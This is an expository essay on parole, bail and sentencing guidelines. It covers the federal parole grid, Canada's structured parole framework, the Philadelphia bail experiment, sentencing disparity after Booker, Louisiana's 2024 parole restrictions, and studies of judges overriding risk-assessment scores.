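The Board reviewed the guidelines every six months. Its staff reported how many decisions fell outside each range and the reasons examiners gave. A high share of departures could mean that the range was too narrow or that examiners were ignoring it, and a very low share could mean that they were applying it mechanically. Staff also collected recurring reasons, such as that the prisoner faced only deportation, and gave examiners a list of situations in which they might consider a departure.

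The Board could change an offense's rating by vote, and its ratings were not always stable. The Mann Act, for example, made it a crime to take women across state lines for immoral purposes. Early in the pilot, the Board rated violations without force as moderate. The first revision lowered commercial violations without force to low moderate, and by September 1975 they were rated high. For a prisoner with a good prognosis, the guideline range in these commercial cases went from 16–20 months to 12–16 months and then to 20–26 months.

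The ranges could also change as actual decisions changed. For a high-severity offense and a fair prognosis, the range was 26 to 32 months, built around a median of 29. If the median rose to 31 and chance was unlikely to explain the increase, the staff would propose 28 to 34. This kept the guidelines realistic, but if examiners gradually became harsher, the standard for judging them would too. The Board had to approve each change, and it published the guidelines for public comment under the federal law on agency rules, so the change would at least be visible.

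### Describing past practice or prescribing policy

Sigler argued that a board should start from past practice because it cannot improve its policy until it knows what that policy is. He expected objections to the weights and welcomed a wide range of opinion about them, but he thought the officials who decide individual cases should all apply the same weights in the meantime.

Leslie Wilkins, who directed the research with Don Gottfredson, separated fairness from justice. By fairness he meant that similar people receive similar treatment, which researchers can check by comparing cases. Justice requires an outside standard. A grid of past medians can therefore make a board fairer by reducing noise in its decisions, but it does not change their average error, and it cannot show that 18 months is the right term for a $10,000 forgery.

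On the severity scale, the researchers ranked an offense as severe if prisoners had served a long time for it. If the Board had always been too hard on a certain crime, the grid would rank that crime as severe and recommend long terms for it, and nothing in the method could reveal the mistake.

But codifying practice preserves some biases more than others. Suppose two groups of prisoners have the same offense and prognosis, but one has typically served 20 months and the other 26. If the groups are equally large, the combined median is about 23 months, and a range of 3 months on either side runs from 20 to 26. Examiners can continue to treat the groups differently without departing from the guidelines. Only a larger difference would fall outside the range. A narrower range would exclude this difference too, but it would leave less room for real differences between cases.

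Bias in the facts used to calculate the score is harder to remove, because examiners apply it by following the rules. Wilkins thought a board was unlikely to be accused of racial bias if it balanced risk, the seriousness of the offense and conduct in prison, and ignored race. Wang objects that risk scores draw on criminal records that reflect years of biased decisions by others in the justice system. If police arrest one group more often for the same behavior, its members will have more convictions and lower scores, even if no examiner considers race.

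Several other items depend on social advantage. A forger could score 6 with one earlier conviction, one earlier incarceration and full points on the four items about age, car theft, parole and opiates. If he had also finished school, held a steady job and had a family to live with, he would score 9. His range would fall from 16–20 months to 12–16, and he could leave after 12 months. These facts may help predict reoffending, but that does not settle whether a prisoner should serve longer because he has no family to live with.

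Written weights do make this argument easier to have. Wilkins pointed out that once a board has an explicit model, anyone can calculate how dropping a factor would change prisoners' terms. Unwritten practice can contain the same biases, but nobody can calculate their effect. Past decisions are therefore a sensible basis for a first draft, but the people who adopt it still need to defend each factor and each range on its merits. The federal Board took on part of that task when it began voting on individual offenses.

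Colorado took a more prescriptive approach, with its legislature deciding in 2010 that the risk of a new crime should be a central consideration in parole. The National Institute of Corrections' *The Future of Parole as a Key Partner in Assuring Public Safety* (2011) describes the resulting guidelines, which use a grid that compares risk with readiness for release instead of offense severity. Readiness depends on programs completed, conduct in prison and plans for life outside, so a prisoner can improve it, unlike the severity of his offense. Prisoners with very low risk should normally get parole at their first hearing, and those with very high risk should normally not. The grid covers the cases in between.

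### Standards, points sheets and structured frameworks

*The Future of Parole in America* (2017) reported that most American parole boards had adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk tools, and it called for evaluation of the results. Boards usually use these tools alongside a much looser legal test, such as the "reasonable probability" of lawful conduct that Wang found in 24 of 35 states. Other states use moral language, such as whether the prisoner will lead "a correct life" (South Carolina) or become a "menace to society" (Michigan).

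A vague standard can cover any case, including those nobody foresaw, but it leaves board members to decide the hardest question, which is how likely success must be to justify release. In the federal test sample, 79 percent of prisoners with a good prognosis and 55 percent of those with a poor one succeeded. One board member could call both figures a reasonable probability and another only the first, and both would be applying the law.

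At the other extreme, an official using a points sheet adds up points for the offense, the record and other facts, and the total leads to a recommendation. Wang found that in some states the guidelines consist of a single worksheet with a single score. Alabama and Texas both use score sheets. A points sheet is easy to apply and check, but in a simple sum each fact counts the same whatever the others are. If a sheet converted its total into months at a fixed rate, a poor prognosis would add the same number of months for a petty thief as for an armed robber. The federal grid avoided this by keeping severity and prognosis separate.

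Officials can also answer a series of questions in order, with each answer determining the next question or the recommendation. Gottfredson, Cosgrove and colleagues developed both sequential guidelines and grids when they took the federal method to seven state authorities (*Classification for Parole Decision Policy*, 1978). A sequence suits a board that treats one fact, such as serious misconduct in prison, as decisive.

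The best-known alternative to scoring comes from Canada. The national parole board, with 73 members and about 19,000 decisions a year, had to balance public safety against rehabilitation using a long list of factors, with no guidance on their importance. In 2004 it asked Ralph Serin, a psychologist at Carleton University, to review its methods. Serin (2018), in *Summary of the Structured Parole Decision Making Framework (SPDMF)*, explains that he built the framework by surveying members about the factors they used and combining their answers with research on reoffending.

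Members begin with a statistical estimate of risk. They then consider seven topics: criminal history, self-control, programs, behavior in prison, evidence of change, the release plan and anything specific to the case. They compare the prisoner with other prisoners on each topic and rate it as aggravating, mitigating or of no impact. If a psychologist's opinion conflicts with the risk score, members must explain how they resolved the conflict. Then they decide and write their reasons.

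The framework assigns no points to its seven topics and has no formula. The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that advises prisons and parole boards, compares such tools to the checklist that test pilots devised after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. A checklist works well against forgetting but does less to reduce disagreement, since two members can give identical ratings and still reach opposite decisions. Serin presents some of this freedom as a strength, because parole boards around the world have often rejected grids and scores as too prescriptive. Canada's board made the framework compulsory in 2011.

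Serin and his students tested the framework on old files. Coders who did not know the original decision or the outcome used the framework to recommend a decision for each file. Overall, their recommendations were 4 to 6 percent more accurate than the board's decisions had been. Agreement between coders was modest at first but rose to 0.82, where 1 is perfect, as the manual and the training improved.

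The gain in accuracy warrants caution. Most of it came from prisoners whom the board had refused and who later stayed out of trouble, but some of them may have become safer during the extra time in prison. The coders also worked without fear of a public scandal, which may have made them more willing to recommend release. Serin reports a much larger improvement, of 40 percent, in 42 cases, but all of those parolees had committed sensational violent crimes after release, so any method that refused more people would have looked more accurate.

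Results from live use are scarcer. Connecticut's board compared outcomes before and after it adopted the framework and found that returns to prison for a new offense fell by 16 percentage points, or 72 percent, which implies a drop from about 22 percent to 6 percent. Other changes in the same period could have contributed, and Serin does not report whether the board also became more selective, which would lower the failure rate by itself. Serin and Renee Gobeil, who helped to develop the framework, also ran small trials in Ohio, Connecticut and Kansas with support from the National Institute of Corrections. In *Analysis of the Use of the Structured Decisionmaking Framework in Three States*, they called their own tool's results preliminary but promising.

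Ohio's parole board has moved gradually from a grid to a structured framework. The Ohio Department of Rehabilitation and Correction's *Ohio Parole Board Guidelines Manual* (2007) kept a two-dimensional grid but made it only a starting point for judging whether a prisoner was suitable for release. By 2024 the board's handbook had a section on the structured framework.

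## How binding to make the guidelines: evidence from sentencing and bail

Officials who reject grids as too prescriptive usually object to losing discretion. Advisory grids avoid that objection, but officials can disregard them, as the grant rates in Alabama and West Virginia suggest some parole boards do. In 1981 Philadelphia's Municipal Court began an experiment to test whether judges would follow bail guidelines they were free to ignore.

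### The Philadelphia bail experiment

A Philadelphia judge could release a defendant on a promise to return for trial or set cash bail, which the defendant had to pay to get out of jail. High bail often kept the defendant in jail, but the judge never had to say that this was the purpose. The National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1984) describes how the criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson studied 4,800 earlier bail decisions and then wrote guidelines with a committee of the court's judges.

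Like the federal parole guidelines, these were a grid. One side ranked charges in 15 levels of severity, and the other divided defendants into five groups by statistical risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Of the 75 cells, 36 recommended release on a promise, 27 recommended a range of cash bail, and 12 allowed either release or low bail. Judges could go outside the recommendation in unusual cases and were asked on the form to note why.

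The researchers chose 16 of the court's 22 judges at random. Eight used the guidelines and eight set bail as usual. The judges who used the guidelines had not volunteered. The researchers assigned judges, not cases, to the two groups because a judge who had seen the guidelines might have applied them to every case. Between January 1981 and March 1982 they collected 120 decisions from each judge, 20 at each of six levels of charge seriousness. They dropped the cases of one guidelines judge who appeared to misunderstand the procedure, leaving 840 decisions with guidelines and 960 without.

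| | Judges using guidelines | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the guidelines, all cases | 76% | 57% |
| Where the grid recommended release | 84% | 71% |
| Where it allowed release or low bail | 92% | 84% |
| Where it recommended cash bail | 65% | 38% |
| Released defendants who willfully missed court within 90 days | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| Released defendants arrested for a new crime within 90 days | 9.8% | 10.8% |

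The other judges were not using the guidelines, but their decisions still matched them 57 percent of the time. The guidelines therefore raised the conformance rate by 19 points, from 57 to 76 percent. The loss of the eighth judge cannot account for the whole difference. Even if that judge had matched the guidelines in none of the 120 cases, the rate for all eight would have been 66 percent, still above the other judges' rate.

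Bail amounts also became more consistent, mainly for serious charges. In the most serious class of felonies, the middle half of bail amounts spanned $3,650 among the guidelines judges and $9,350 among the others. Median bail in that class was also lower among the guidelines judges, at $3,000 instead of $4,050, but the spread shrank much more.

The researchers also stressed that the overall variance in bail fell by more than half. This is weaker evidence because the guidelines judges set much lower bail on average ($1,877 compared with $3,110), and smaller amounts naturally vary by fewer dollars. Relative to the average, the standard deviation was slightly higher with guidelines, although a few very large bail amounts strongly affect that figure.

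The experiment found no gain in accuracy. Chance could easily account for the small differences in missed court dates and new arrests. The researchers had hoped that judges who could see each defendant's risk group would rely on it more, but risk by itself explained only about 6 percent of the variance in bail in both groups of judges. They concluded that detention was about equally common under the two methods, but their tables are inconsistent. One shows the guidelines judges detaining 27 percent of defendants and another shows 32 percent, compared with 27 percent for the other judges.

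Philadelphia offered favorable conditions for advisory guidelines. The court's own judges had helped to write them, and two members of the drafting committee were among the eight judges who used them. *Policy Guidelines for Bail* (Goldkamp and Gottfredson, 1985) presents the project as a collaboration between researchers and the court. The judges also knew that researchers were recording their decisions. Even so, some consistently failed to give reasons for departing from the guidelines. Because no group of judges had to follow the guidelines, the experiment cannot show how much more a binding version would have achieved.

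Don Gottfredson, who helped direct the federal parole research, kept a sign in his office with the joke that if voluntary compliance worked, Moses would have come down from the mountain with "ten guidelines". In his preface to the Philadelphia study, he wrote that the useful question is under what circumstances voluntary guidelines work. The Philadelphia court adopted the guidelines for all its judges in spring 1982.

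### Legal force and the width of the range

How much a guideline constrains an official depends only partly on its legal status. According to *Sentencing*, sixteen American jurisdictions had sentencing guidelines in 1999, and in seven states these were advisory. Some of the seven required judges to explain in writing any sentence outside the recommended range. This requirement puts light pressure on judges to conform, since a sentence inside the range takes less work. The explanations also show the sentencing commission which guidelines judges find unreasonable.

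Minnesota's guidelines are presumptive, which puts more pressure on judges to follow them. A judge who departs must state "substantial and compelling reasons", and the losing side can appeal. A sentence within the range needs no explanation, and neither side can appeal it. Judges can therefore avoid extra work and the risk of reversal by conforming, even when they think the guideline is wrong.

North Carolina went further and allowed no departures, but its ranges were wide. For one combination of offense and record, a judge could choose any prison term from 15 to 31 months, or a punishment such as intensive probation, and no appeal court could question the choice. The federal guidelines of the time permitted departures but had much narrower ranges, with the top generally no more than 25 percent above the bottom (100 to 125 months, for example). A North Carolina judge therefore had more freedom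 than a federal judge in ordinary cases, even though the state's guidelines were mandatory and the federal ones presumptive, but less freedom in exceptional cases.

Conformance rates from different systems are hard to compare because some guidelines recommend wide ranges. In the early 1990s, Pennsylvania recommended three to ten years for third-degree murder, so two judges could both conform while giving sentences seven years apart.

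### Federal sentencing before Booker

The federal guidelines took effect in November 1987, under a 1984 law that also phased out federal parole. A permanent commission wrote them, as Frankel had proposed. The grid has 43 levels of offense seriousness and six categories of criminal history, or 258 cells. To find the offense level, a judge starts with a base figure for the crime and adjusts it for facts such as the weight of the drugs or the amount of money lost. The judge subtracts two levels if the defendant accepts responsibility.

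Before 2005 a judge could depart from the resulting range if the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped to convict someone else, or if the judge found that the case involved something the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. These guidelines were presumptive, since judges could depart from them for stated reasons, but they were enforced unusually strictly and writers usually call them mandatory. A 1997 comparison in *Sentencing* put the chance that an appeal court would reverse a sentence under these guidelines at ten times the chance in Minnesota and fifty times the chance in Pennsylvania.

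The effect on consistency was hard to measure. In 1991 the Sentencing Commission reported that similar cases were receiving more similar sentences than before, but it had defined similar cases by the factors in the guidelines. Anderson, Kling and Stith pointed out in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999) that the result showed only that sentences matched the guidelines more closely than they had before the guidelines existed.

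Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges in the same courthouse who had been assigned cases at random. The average prison terms given by two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987, and by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months, from 1988 to 1993. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had become longer. The study compared the same judges in both periods, so turnover among judges does not explain the change.

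Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), a study by Sentencing Commission researchers titled *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, also found that the judge's identity explained less of the variation in sentences, falling from 2.32 percent in 1984–85 to 1.24 percent in 1994–95. Yang (2013) quotes these figures in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*. Comparisons of averages miss pattern noise, so the small percentages do not show that judges hardly mattered.

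These studies are probably right about the direction of change, but the guidelines may not have caused all of it. Congress was also enacting mandatory minimum sentences for many crimes, which would have narrowed judges' choices anyway. Anderson and colleagues also compared the sentences judges announced, not the time prisoners served. Before 1987, the parole board used its own guidelines to decide how much of many sentences prisoners served. If the board reduced some of the differences between judges, then differences in time served fell by less than differences in announced sentences.

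### What changed after Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. It loosened them further in 2007, when *Gall* barred appeal courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagreed with the policy behind it.

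After *Booker*, judges still have to calculate the guidelines range and explain any sentence outside it, and appeal courts may presume that a sentence inside it is reasonable. The system therefore resembles a presumptive one with weak appeals. In November 2025 an amendment removed most departures from the guidelines manual, so a judge who goes outside the range now generally relies on the broader authority that *Booker* created.

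The first detailed evidence on consistency came from Ryan Scott's 2010 study of ten judges in Boston. According to Yang's summary, Scott found that a judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the court's harsh and lenient judges came to differ by more than two years on average. Some judges still sentenced below the range in about 16 percent of cases, as they had before *Booker*, while others did so in as many as 53 percent.

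Ten judges in one courthouse could be unusual, so Yang studied records of more than 600,000 defendants sentenced across the country from 2000 to 2009, again relying on random assignment. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge in the same court, and the difference grew to 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

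Yang's figures can be roughly compared with the earlier research by converting them to the average gap between two judges picked at random. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, that gap is about 1.13 standard deviations, which implies about 3 months before *Booker* and 6 months after the 2007 decisions. The later gap is larger than the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found before there were guidelines, although the two studies used different samples and methods.

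The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) followed judges in 30 cities through 2017. It calculated the average percentage difference between each judge's sentences and the guideline minimum, then compared it with the city's average. If the harshest judge in a city was 5 percentage points above that average and the most lenient was 15 below, the spread was 20 points. The average spread across the cities was 18.2 points between *Booker* and *Gall*, 23.7 from *Gall* until 2011, and 27.6 from 2011 to 2017. The spread rose in 25 of the 30 cities over the whole period.

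The spread depends on only two judges in each city, so one unusual judge can change it greatly. The standard deviation uses every judge, and it rose too, from 5.8 to 7.7 to 8.3. The guidelines were advisory throughout these years, so their formal status cannot explain the growth. Weaker appellate review after 2007 is one likely cause, and turnover is another. In the published version of her study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, Yang (2014) found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the stricter system. If so, officials used to binding rules may keep following them for years, and an early evaluation of a switch to advisory guidelines will underestimate its effect.

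Oklahoma City is an exception. Its judges grew more consistent with one another as they moved away from the guidelines. Law360 reports that the city's spread fell from 32.1 points to 6.9 while its average sentence went from 1 percent below the guideline minimum to more than 19 percent below. Philadelphia's federal court had the widest spread, at 63.8 points, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission.

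### Why studies of Booker seem to disagree

Some researchers report that *Booker* changed little, but most of them measured something other than differences between judges. Hofer (2019), in *Federal Sentencing after Booker*, found surprisingly little effect on the severity of sentences or the use of prison. Judges sentenced below the range more often, but the guidelines still pulled their decisions toward it. According to *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker*, a court's shared sense of the normal sentence tends to change more slowly than the law, which is a reason to expect this result.

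The average sentence can stay the same while differences between judges grow. Suppose one judge gives 50 months on average and a colleague gives 54, and after a change in the law they give 42 and 62. The gap between them grows from 4 months to 20, but if their caseloads are equal, the court's average is still 52 months. If each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, the racial gap does not change either.

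The findings conflict most directly on race. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that demographic differences, including the longer average sentences of Black men compared with white men, grew after *Booker* and then persisted. Yang cites other researchers who reanalyzed the question and found no significant change, at least in sentence length. A literature review by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes a study that found racial gaps were generally smaller in periods when judges had more discretion, and that attributed much of the problem to mandatory minimums.

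Researchers disagree partly because only some of them adjust for the charge. If prosecutors bring charges with mandatory minimums more often against Black defendants, researchers who adjust leave the effect of that difference out of the measured racial gap, and those who don't may wrongly attribute it to judges. Results also depend on whether researchers study only the length of prison terms or also the decision to imprison.

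None of this casts much doubt on the finding that federal judges' sentences grew further apart. Two studies that used random assignment found that the judge's effect on the sentence roughly doubled, and the Commission, using a different method, found that differences between judges kept growing. The evidence is much less clear on whether *Booker* made sentencing more discriminatory, and there is little evidence that advisory guidelines stopped influencing judges altogether, as some had feared.

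### Discretion moves to prosecutors

Guidelines that bind judges do not bind officials who act earlier in the case, such as prosecutors. Stith (2008), in *The Arc of the Pendulum*, notes that scholars first saw the federal guidelines as moving power from judges to the Sentencing Commission and later focused on the power that moved to prosecutors. When the guideline range is narrow, the charge largely determines the sentence. One prosecutor might bring a charge with a ten-year minimum where another would accept one that leads to five years.

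Prosecutors also controlled the most common type of departure from the guidelines. In the mid-1990s, nearly 20 percent of federal defendants received a lower sentence for helping the authorities, which a judge could grant only if the prosecutor requested it. Only 10 to 12 percent received a departure because the judge found their case atypical.

The Commission had foreseen that prosecutors might use charges to control sentences. In its "relevant conduct" rule, it told judges to count related wrongdoing even if the prosecutor had not charged it. Under such a rule, the Michigan narcotics sellers Dawson described could have pleaded guilty to possession and still faced a sentence that reflected the sales. *Booker Circumvention* (Lynch, 2019) discusses this safeguard alongside early research showing that people in the courts got around the guidelines anyway.

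One method was for the prosecution and defense to agree on the facts. If they tell the court that a case involved less of a drug than the police seized, the judge may calculate a lower range and sentence within it, and the records then show that the sentence conformed to the guidelines. In a survey that Anderson and colleagues cite, chief probation officers in two-thirds of the responding districts said that guilty pleas often came with agreements about guideline facts or calculations. A high conformance rate can therefore hide bargaining over the facts used to calculate the range.

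The rule also could not undo a mandatory minimum, which binds the judge whatever the guidelines recommend. Yang found that prosecutors did not apply these minimums uniformly to eligible defendants. They appeared to consider which judge had the case, possibly by replacing the original indictment after the court assigned a judge. Some apparent disagreement between judges may therefore come from prosecutors. Yang warns that proposals to reduce disparity by restricting judges again may overlook this.

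A gatekeeper that adopts binding criteria should therefore find out who supplies the facts and classifications the criteria depend on. If that person can negotiate these inputs with the applicant, stricter criteria may just move the decision to an earlier stage that leaves less of a record.

### Different cases, the same sentence

Binding rules can also give the same sentence to offenders who should get different ones, and studies of differences between judges cannot detect this error. Suppose the right sentences for two fraud offenders are 12 and 24 months, and a mandatory rule gives both 18. All judges agree, so there is no noise, but each sentence is wrong by six months and the mean squared error is 36. Without the rule, judges might give each offender the right sentence on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and the mean squared error would be 16. The rule would be better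 if the standard deviation were above 6 months.

Nobody can do this calculation for real sentences, because people disagree about which sentence is right. Anderson and colleagues therefore studied only the variation caused by which judge decides, and acknowledged that sentencing under the guidelines might have become too uniform. Their example was federal law's very different sentences for equal amounts of crack and powder cocaine. If every judge applies that distinction, there is no variation between judges, but critics can still call the sentences unjust. *Kimbrough*, a crack case, freed judges to reject the distinction on policy grounds.

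Rules also tend to favor facts that are easy to count. A 2025 essay, *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, argues that federal sentencing relies too heavily on drug quantity and financial loss, as it did before *Booker*. These numbers are easy to check but can be poor measures of the defendant's role in the crime.

Most federal judges think the stricter system went too far. In a 1996 survey, 73 percent said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. In 2010, 75 percent said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3 percent preferred the mandatory system used before *Booker*. Judges have an interest in keeping their discretion, but they also see facts about defendants that a grid leaves out.

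### Louisiana's automatic bar to parole

The strictest rules exclude some prisoners from parole before any official considers their cases. A 2024 Louisiana law abolished parole for people convicted after August 1 of that year and tightened the conditions for those already in prison. They now need three years with a clean disciplinary record instead of one, and a computerized risk score that rates them low-risk. The score does not reflect their efforts at rehabilitation, and its designers did not intend it for individual parole decisions. According to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years*, a joint investigation with ProPublica, no other state uses such a score to automatically bar people from parole.

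The board released 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, a fall of 78 percent. Over the same periods, hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. Dividing releases by hearings gives a grant rate of about 48 percent before and 26 percent after.

If the board had decided the 714 hearings at its old grant rate, it would have released about 343 people. By this calculation, the drop in hearings accounts for 515 of the 673 lost releases, or roughly three-quarters, and the lower grant rate accounts for the other 158. But the split depends on which change is counted first. If the board had still held 1,785 hearings but at the new grant rate, it would have released about 462 people, so the lower rate would account for more than half of the lost releases.

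The new eligibility rules probably explain much of the drop in hearings, but the figures do not separate people barred by the score from those barred by their disciplinary records. The board's director, Francis Abbott, points to another cause. Reforms in 2017 had made more prisoners eligible, and by 2024 the board had already dealt with many of them. That would have reduced hearings even without the new law.

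The fall in the grant rate is more surprising. The eligibility rules removed prisoners with recent misconduct or higher risk scores, so those who still got hearings should have been stronger candidates on those measures. Abbott replies that the board's cases are harder because prisoners convicted of violent and sexual crimes now make up a larger share of the prison population. The rate also fell because the law now requires a unanimous vote in every case, where a majority had sometimes been enough, and because Landry has appointed five of the seven members.

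Requiring a unanimous vote can by itself greatly reduce how often a panel grants release. If each member of a three-person panel independently favors release in 60 percent of cases, a majority will favor it in 65 percent, but all three will favor it in only 22 percent. The actual effect would be smaller, because real panel members hear the same evidence and so agree more often than they would if their votes were independent.

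The new appointees clearly matter too. Two of them voted for release in about 21 percent of their cases, while the chair, whom the previous governor appointed, did so nearly twice as often. The board assigns members to cases at random, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The unanimity rule gives the strictest members extra power because any one of them can block a release. If three members are drawn at random from seven, 71 percent of panels will include at least one of the two appointees.

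In August, for example, four of five members voted to release Ray Soileau, who was serving 14 years for hitting his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother asked the board to let him come home, and the assistant police chief supported him. One of the two strictest appointees voted no, so Soileau stayed in prison. The old law would also have required a unanimous vote, because he had assaulted an officer, but he must now wait five years to apply again instead of two.

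Landry defends the restrictions as a way to protect the public from unreformed criminals. According to state figures, 40.3 percent of people who left prison at the end of their sentences returned to crime within five years, compared with 22.2 percent of those released on parole. The difference suggests that the old board could, to some extent, tell lower-risk prisoners from higher-risk ones without an automatic bar. It does not prove that parole prevents crime, since the board chose the people it thought safest.

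The board could separate the effect of the voting rule from that of its new members by recounting its recent votes under the old rule. The unanimity requirement would account for each refusal that became a release in the recount. The rest of the fall in the grant rate would have to come from the members or the cases they heard.

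## When decision makers overrule a score

Louisiana's parole board cannot free a prisoner whose risk score is too high, but most officials who receive a score can override it. An override may bring in something the score leaves out, such as the psychologist's report that helped Dawson's car thief win parole, but it may also bring back the noise that scores are supposed to reduce. A conformance rate counts good and bad overrides alike.

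### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers can't easily check whether the official or the score is right more often, because they never see what a detained defendant or a refused parole applicant would have done if released. They could judge the score by the low-scoring people whom judges did release, but this would make the score look more accurate than it is if judges had detained the dangerous ones for reasons missing from the records.

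Researchers can get round this problem when courts assign cases at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges receive similar groups of low-scoring defendants. One releases 80 percent, and 12 percent of those released get into trouble. The other releases 90 percent, and 13 percent of those released get into trouble. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives 14 percent, an estimate for the whole group, including the people the judges detained. The estimate becomes less reliable the further the line extends.

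A fair test also has to separate a judge's skill from her strictness, because a strict judge may have few failures only because she releases few people. If she releases 80 percent of her defendants, researchers should compare her failure rate with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores. If she overrules the score only to be stricter, she will still release the lowest-scoring people, and the two rates will match. Any difference shows whether she ranks defendants by risk better or worse than the score does.

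### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, and recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overruled 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

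The researchers counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. The misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, an increase of about 15 percent, than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Sixty-nine percent of all judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

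The comparison with chance is less secure than the comparison with the algorithm. Its 69 percent figure has a margin of error of about 28 points in either direction. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9 percent of those they did release. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply a misconduct rate of about 9 percent among those they detained. That would be surprisingly low for a group that included many of the highest scores, but the margin of error on the 14.7 percent is wide enough that the rate among detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent.

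Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis using only new arrests, only violent ones, and a measure weighted by the cost of each type of misconduct, because a judge who cares more about violence than about missed court dates might otherwise seem unskilled. The results were similar. The judges had little chance to learn anything missing from the algorithm's data, since they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A parole board that interviews the prisoner may have more to add to a score.

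The researchers compared judges who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm with the rest. Both groups overruled it about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts. The difference seemed to come from how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After another defendant committed a serious violent offense while awaiting trial, they also detained more low-risk defendants, which did not reduce misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance to race, while the stronger judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money problems.

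These contrasts are only suggestive, because the stronger group probably included some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Still, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for chance. A court could therefore, in principle, give more discretion to its best judges, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, even though each judge had decided at least 100 cases.

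Judges sometimes change how often they override scores for reasons that have little to do with the defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

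### A default that lost its force in Kentucky

In June 2011, a Kentucky law made no money bail the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could overrule the default but had to give a reason (*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*). Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed their bail decisions sharply at first, then gradually returned toward their old habits. The law produced only a small increase in the share of defendants released before trial. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time, so having to give a reason evidently did little to deter judges.

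The default still had some effect, even though it gave judges no new information about risk, since most of them had already been using the same risk levels before the law. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, comparing defendants who qualified for the default with high-risk defendants who did not, before and after the law. For cases near the cutoff, the recommendation alone made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to waive money bail. The rate of waiving money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, whom judges must already have recognized as low-risk.

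Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Sharing the blame would partly offset the pressure on officials to avoid visible mistakes. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, since some judges may instead have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

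Judges varied in how closely they followed the default. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. About three-quarters of this difference arose because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the default, rather than because individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently. If every judge had followed the default, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. Because judges were free to depart from the default, the actual gap was 9.3 points.

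### Overrides that serve another aim

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing nonviolent felons, to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison to alternative punishments. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion, who were otherwise nearly alike. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion. *Judging Risk*, a separate study of sentencing data and judges' attitudes, found that use of the score varied greatly from judge to judge.

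The score changed who went to prison but not how many people did. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

Much of the explanation is that judges are lenient with young offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of future crime, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, while full compliance would have raised it by 15. This leniency reflects a disagreement about what sentences are for, which data on reoffending cannot settle. A researcher who assumed that judges cared only about reoffending would mistake it for poor prediction. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate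 that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

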